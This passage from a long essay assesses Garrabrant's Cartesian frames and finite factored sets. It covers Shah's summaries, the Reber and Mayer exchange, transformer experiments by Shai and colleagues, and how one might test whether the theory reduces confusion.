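Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarized both frameworks for his *Alignment Newsletter*. He liked frames, but in 2020 he told readers to treat them as a way of thinking about agency and not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. A frame begins with options that an agent can freely choose between, but a trained network computes one output for each input. Its weights don't show which other outputs were open to it, so the modeller has to decide that before applying the framework.

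Shah suggested picturing a network in these terms as choosing its own weights, and so choosing a function from inputs to outputs. If the weights could produce every possible function, the output could depend on the input in any way, and the network would observe its input in Garrabrant's sense.

Real networks don't meet this condition. The simplest artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two binary inputs, it can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions, all except "the inputs match" and "the inputs differ". To observe its first input, the neuron would have to be able to follow any one of those 14 functions when that input is 1 and any other when it is 0. But copying the second input when the first is 1 and reversing it when the first is 0 means computing "the inputs match", which the neuron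 can't do. So by the definition it does not observe its first input, even though suitable weights make it copy that input perfectly.

Larger networks can compute many more functions, but a network that is missing even one still fails Garrabrant's definition of observation. Shah noted that this makes the definition black-and-white. Machine learning would need one that allows for degrees of observation.

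### Learned features

Shah saw a closer connection between factored sets and machine learning. Much of the power of deep learning comes from networks learning useful features that people once had to design. Theories of causal inference usually take the features as given, so Shah presented factored sets as a way to reason about causes among features that nobody listed in advance. At the end of his 2021 summary, he conceded that "we actually haven't done that yet", beyond a few examples of causal inference.

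David Reber asked about this gap on LessWrong in January 2023, wanting to know whether anyone was looking for an efficient algorithm that could discover a dozen, or hundreds, of causal variables from data. He hoped to use one to learn objects and their physics from video, or to identify the concepts inside a language model. Failing that, he asked whether the framework held any lessons for existing work on causal representation learning.

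Mayer replied that a write-up on the decidability of temporal inference for finite sets was under way, and that efficiency would probably come next. Mayer was also extending the theory to infinite sets and expected to publish in about a month, probably under the name Logical Time Theory. Mayer did not address the question about lessons for existing methods. Judging by titles, only the work on infinite sets appears in LessWrong's index.

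Someone then asked why uncountable sets were needed. Mayer gave the example of real-valued measurements that lie almost exactly on a diagonal line, from which one might infer that two quantities are the same. The aim was to guarantee that, with enough data, one gets close to the truth even if the underlying model is infinite. Applying the theory to measurements from a real network would require such a guarantee.

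### Where the theory and the networks differ

Even with a fast algorithm, factored sets would be an awkward fit for learned features. In a factored set, the values of all the factors together determine everything about the modeled world. Learned features are determined by the input but don't fully determine it. For example, knowing that a network detects a dog in a photograph leaves most of the photograph's contents unknown. Shah suggested thinking of learned features as an important subset of a complete list of factors. This keeps the theory consistent, but a researcher who starts from a network has only the subset.

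Networks also learn features because those features help with a task. Shah illustrated factorizations with six items: chai, Caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, Sprite and strawberry sorbet. The type of food (drink, savoury or dessert) and the temperature (hot or cold) together pick out one item. So do the first letter and the number of words. Shah remarked that type and temperature might be better for someone who wants to know which items need a glass. Given records of what customers order, Garrabrant's method of inference would ignore that use and compare the two factorizations only by which answers are independent of each other.

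The number of candidate variables is another obstacle. Garrabrant told Filan that ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 possible worlds, and that the number of variables one can define on those worlds is "obnoxiously huge". That number has more than 1,900 digits. A language model's internal activity consists of thousands of continuously varying numbers. Mayer's extension covers continuous quantities in principle, but it does not provide a way to search for the factors.

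### Experiments on trained models

In early December 2026, five searches of the preprint server arXiv and one web search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applies either framework to a trained model, judging by titles and summaries. The searches did not cover news.

An earlier paper, *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, does use frames to describe language models. It treats a language model as a simulator, a system that can act out many characters. Each character is one party in a many-agent frame, and a separate function selects the next piece of text. The description is abstract, and the author, Luke Marks, concedes that the formal approach makes implementation much less straightforward. Marks also considers the distinction between agent and environment, the starting point of Cartesian frames, an unneeded complication and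 drops it from the model of simulators.

The most relevant experiments came from researchers who did not use Garrabrant's work. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network trained on a world made of parts comes to represent the parts separately. They ran five hidden processes in parallel. At each step, three processes each produced one of three symbols and two each produced one of four, and each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations had its own number. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, saw only these numbers and learned to predict the next one.

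To predict well, the network has to track what the past implies about the five processes. It could track them jointly, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions (independent directions in which its internal activity can vary), or separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The directions for different processes were also nearly at right angles. The main network had only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480, enough for the joint representation, gave similar results.

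Shai and colleagues call these directions orthogonal in the geometric sense, not Garrabrant's, but the 432 numbers with the five symbols as factors are a finite factored set in his sense. A set of 432 elements has more than 10⁹⁴⁶ factorizations with factors of these sizes. The network learned the right one without going through them all, and after training its first layer already grouped the numbers by their hidden symbols. Nobody has published a method based on factored sets that could do the same.

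A second experiment shows why exact independence is a poor fit for networks. Shai and colleagues replaced some of the numbers with random ones. An observer can't tell which numbers are real, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking the processes separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when noise was rare, but when it was common they later used more dimensions and made better predictions.

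In a factored set model of the same data, whether noise replaced the number is an extra factor. All five observed symbols depend on it, so no two of them are orthogonal, whether noise replaces the number one time in a thousand or one time in two. The networks treated these cases very differently. Garrabrant's definitions cannot express that a factorization is nearly right, and a nearly right factorization is probably the most one can hope for in a system trained on real data.

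The experiments also leave open a problem that factored sets might help with. Shai and colleagues knew what the parts were because they had built them, and they write that finding such parts without that knowledge will require new tools. Reber was asking for something similar. Shai and colleagues do not cite Garrabrant's work, although they do cite an earlier paper that Filan co-wrote.

*elementary condensation*, a LessWrong post, takes another approach to finding concepts. It uses a theory called condensation, which scores an arrangement of concepts by how much one has to look up to answer questions. Suppose three words share a topic, which takes one bit to record, and each word has one further bit of its own. If an arrangement stores the topic once for all three words, answering a question about the first two takes three bits. If it instead stores the topic as shared by only the second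 and third words, and stores the first word separately in full, the same question takes four bits because the topic is looked up twice. The post then considers whether concepts built from a network's activity look more like the first arrangement. Unlike orthogonality, such a score can rank one imperfect arrangement above another.

### Garrabrant's reply

Garrabrant did not intend his mathematics to run on a network. He told Filan that the blue and "grue" example was a proof of concept, because it shows that whether a concept is basic can be a statistical fact about raw data. He described this as a side effect of his work on embedded agency, but he also took it as a reason to work so abstractly, since abstract results can matter in areas they weren't meant for.

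Filan agreed that existing methods needed better theory. Chris Olah and colleagues had used non-negative matrix factorization, which describes a network's activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns, to look for meaningful combinations of neurons. As far as Filan could tell, they chose it because it gave good results, and nobody had a theory of why the patterns should add but never subtract. Other researchers drew up a list of concepts and checked whether single neurons or random combinations of neurons matched them better, a test that cannot find concepts missing from the list.

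Filan also raised a difficulty for Garrabrant's idea: working out which concepts are good is a different problem from working out which concepts a system uses. If a network has learned "grue", a proof that blue is more basic does not help to interpret the network. The experiments by Shai and colleagues narrow this gap in simple cases, since their transformers came to represent the parts that had generated the data. But with noisy data, the networks at first used a factored description that did not fit the data, so a theory of the best concepts would have misdescribed them at that stage.

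In their 2024 paper on factored space models, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a more speculative use. Some language models can already be described as thinking about their own thinking, so that a summary of a thought influences the thoughts it summarizes. Such a system may have no separate levels of abstraction, so a theory that relates variables at any level might help people understand it. The paper does not work out an example.

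The reply is a stronger defense of Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant offered as a way of thinking, than of factored sets, whose relevance to learned features was part of the argument for studying them. Five years later, researchers who study learned features have made progress with other methods.

### Tests of deconfusion

A theory meant only for people still has to improve their thinking, which is hard to show. Someone can feel less confused after replacing a hard question with an easier one. Proving theorems is not enough, because theorems can be proved about any precise definition, even one that misses the point. And if nobody says beforehand what would count as failure, no result can show that the work has failed.

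Garrabrant's defence starts from concepts that already cause trouble. He told Filan that decisions are important, but that the edge cases suggest decision theory rests on something "kind of hacky". When the pieces of a subject don't fit together, he goes down one level to see what they consist of. This implies that the new concepts should handle the cases where the old ones failed. They should also meet Soares's standard, that the benefit should pass to other people.

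The following table applies five possible tests, each to one claim from the frameworks.

| Test | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New theorems | Orthogonality matches independence under every distribution that factorizes | Passed, with proofs for finite sets and an extension to infinite ones |
| Questions dissolved | A better account of time makes it clearer what an agent is | Not passed, by Garrabrant's own account in 2021 |
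| Changed habits of thought | To observe a fact is to be able to make one's choice depend on it | Passed for a few readers |
| Use by others | Factored sets can find causal variables that nobody listed | Not passed; Reber asked for a method and did not get one |
| Safer systems | Knowing which concepts are basic helps people oversee AI systems | No example found |

New theorems are the easiest of these tests to check, but among the least informative about whether confusion has been reduced. They are stronger evidence when they connect definitions that people had separate reasons to accept. The theorem that eight definitions of observation agree is good evidence of this kind, because a badly chosen definition would be unlikely to match seven others.

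Garrabrant told Filan that factored sets had left him "a little more confused" about the definition of an agent. He had thought of agency as a kind of time travel, a description *Pythia* also uses, but this made less sense once he had a theory in which time contains no loops. The change could still be progress if the old definition worked only because the concept of time was unclear, but it leaves the definition of an agent unsettled.

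He had one idea for rescuing the definition. Learning a fact changes histories, so it can change which question comes before which, and perhaps agents are systems in which different orders disagree. Suppose a machine tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes to open, then reads the number inside. What it reads depends on the coin and on both envelopes, so "what is in the two envelopes?" comes strictly before "what does the machine read?". If we learn that the coin picked the second envelope, the reading depends on that envelope alone, so the question about the reading now comes strictly before the question about both envelopes. The two orders disagree, but the machine has no goals and makes no predictions, so disagreement alone is too common to define agency.

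The evidence on habits of thought is more favourable to frames. Shah already liked the idea that observing a fact means being able to act on it, but he said he had not realized until he read the sequence that this requires the environment to have all the control over the fact. He also valued having a precise way to compare different boundaries around an agent. These specific gains support Pace's more personal account of what frames had taught him.

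Factored sets did less well here, even for Garrabrant, who invented them. When he worked through an example of temporal inference, he was still picturing one of Pearl's graphs. He said this seemed like a bad sign, though not a strong one, since the framework was new. Conditional orthogonality has a shorter definition than d-separation, but he also found it harder to picture. Habryka's later review describes the same tendency to go back to graphs.

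### Notation and category theory

Shah checks foundational theory by asking whether one can explain the key results without esoteric notation. He thought frames did very well on this test. He had skipped most of the proofs, yet could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. With factored sets, he could state the fundamental theorem but had no good intuition for why it holds. He followed each step of the proof, but "globally it's just a sequence of non-trivial steps to me".

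| Result | Explanation without notation |
|---|---|
| Frames: no fact is both controllable and observable | An agent that could base its choice on such a fact could decide to make it false whenever it is true |
| Frames: over time, an agent loses control and gains observation | By the second move in chess, White can no longer change the first move but can respond to Black's reply |
| Frames: the general definition of a subagent | Shah left it out of his summary as too unintuitive |
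| Factored sets: inferring which of three bits is derived | If any two bits determine the third and only one pair is independent, that pair is basic |
| Factored sets: the fundamental theorem | Shah could explain what it states, but not why it is true |

The newer proof of the fundamental theorem partly answers Shah's complaint, because its main idea can be stated in one sentence. If a factor matters to two questions, those questions are dependent under some distribution.

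Shah's summary of frames left out nearly all the category theory, so most of the philosophical content does not depend on that theory. In the 2021 frames paper, Garrabrant and colleagues also moved the categorical details to an appendix and used matrices in the main text, but they kept morphisms, which they considered one of the framework's novel strengths.

Apart from the operations for combining agents, the best argument for the categorical approach is its definition of a subagent, which Shah omitted. One frame is a subagent of another if every morphism from the first to ⊥ factors through the second, where ⊥ is the frame whose agent picks a world. Garrabrant admitted to Filan that this definition is opaque, but he trusted it because it is so short and agrees with another definition that is easier to recognize.

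Shah's example of a team helps to show what it means. Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only possible worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". In Alice's frame, Bob is part of the environment:

| Alice's option | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | pressed | pressed |
| Do not press | pressed | not pressed |

The team can bring about either world, and its environment has only one option. A morphism from Alice's frame to ⊥ amounts to fixing one of her columns. For it to factor through the team's frame, each of Alice's options in that column must give the same world as some option of the team. If Bob presses, both her options match the team's "pressed". If he does not, they match "pressed" and "not pressed". Alice is therefore a subagent of the team. The team is not a subagent of Alice, because it can guarantee "not pressed" and she cannot. When the team's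 environment has more than one option, the matching must work for all of them.

Garrabrant used this definition to translate subagents into factored sets. In the translation, the smaller agent's choice must be orthogonal to the world given the larger agent's choice. For example, once one knows what the team did to the button, learning what Alice did adds no information about the button. Orthogonality is symmetric, so the condition still holds if Alice's choice and the world are swapped. The original definition is not symmetric, and Garrabrant thought the translation might have lost something.

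Factored sets otherwise use only sets and partitions. When Filan asked why, Garrabrant said he had worked out most of a categorical version, but he trusted his taste in category theory less and kept changing the version instead of finishing it. The combinatorial version also has almost no prerequisites. He offered to talk to anyone who wanted to convert it. In the comments under the 2021 talk, one reader attempted a translation that failed at histories.

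Garrabrant knew of another definition of conditional orthogonality that he expected to look better in categorical terms. Under this definition, we merge as few factors as possible until what we have learned no longer links one factor to another, instead of computing histories. For example, if we learn that the first two of three bits match, we merge those two into a single factor with four values. Only 00 and 11 remain possible, and either can occur with either value of the third bit. The first and third bits now belong to separate factors, so they are orthogonal, as they are under the original definition. This version replaces the condition about mixing elements with merging factors, and readers who know no category theory might find it easier too.

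### Whether there is enough time

One objection to this kind of research is that it is too slow. MIRI turned to policy partly because it doubted that technical work would succeed in time. Mayer's full paper on infinite sets, for example, appeared nearly two years after the question raised in the exchange with Reber. Such delays are to be expected when one or two people do most of the work.

Garrabrant's way of working adds to the problem. While Demski was building on Logical Induction, Garrabrant went back to study the notion of time it relies on. He told Filan that he tends to "just keep going backwards into the abstract", and his move from frames to factored sets fits that pattern. If the foundations are faulty, this saves other people from building on them. But each step back postpones any application, and the rule of going down a level when the pieces don't fit sets no limit on the number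 of levels.

AI systems that can prove research-level theorems weaken the argument from slowness for part of this work, because that part doesn't have to wait for another mathematician to take an interest. The four problems that Garrabrant posed in 2021 are precise enough to give to such a system, and a computer can check a formal proof. AI systems could also write and test the algorithms that Reber wanted.

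Choosing the definitions is harder to hand over to AI systems, because no proof can show that "before" captures what people mean by time, or that a modeller has drawn the boundary of an agent in the right place. The envelope examples in the 2021 discussion tested the definition of "before" more severely than any theorem did. An AI system could produce many more such examples, but people would still have to judge what they show about the concept. AI systems may also speed up the development of more capable AI. If they do, faster theory will help with the deadline only if they speed up theory more than the rest of the field.
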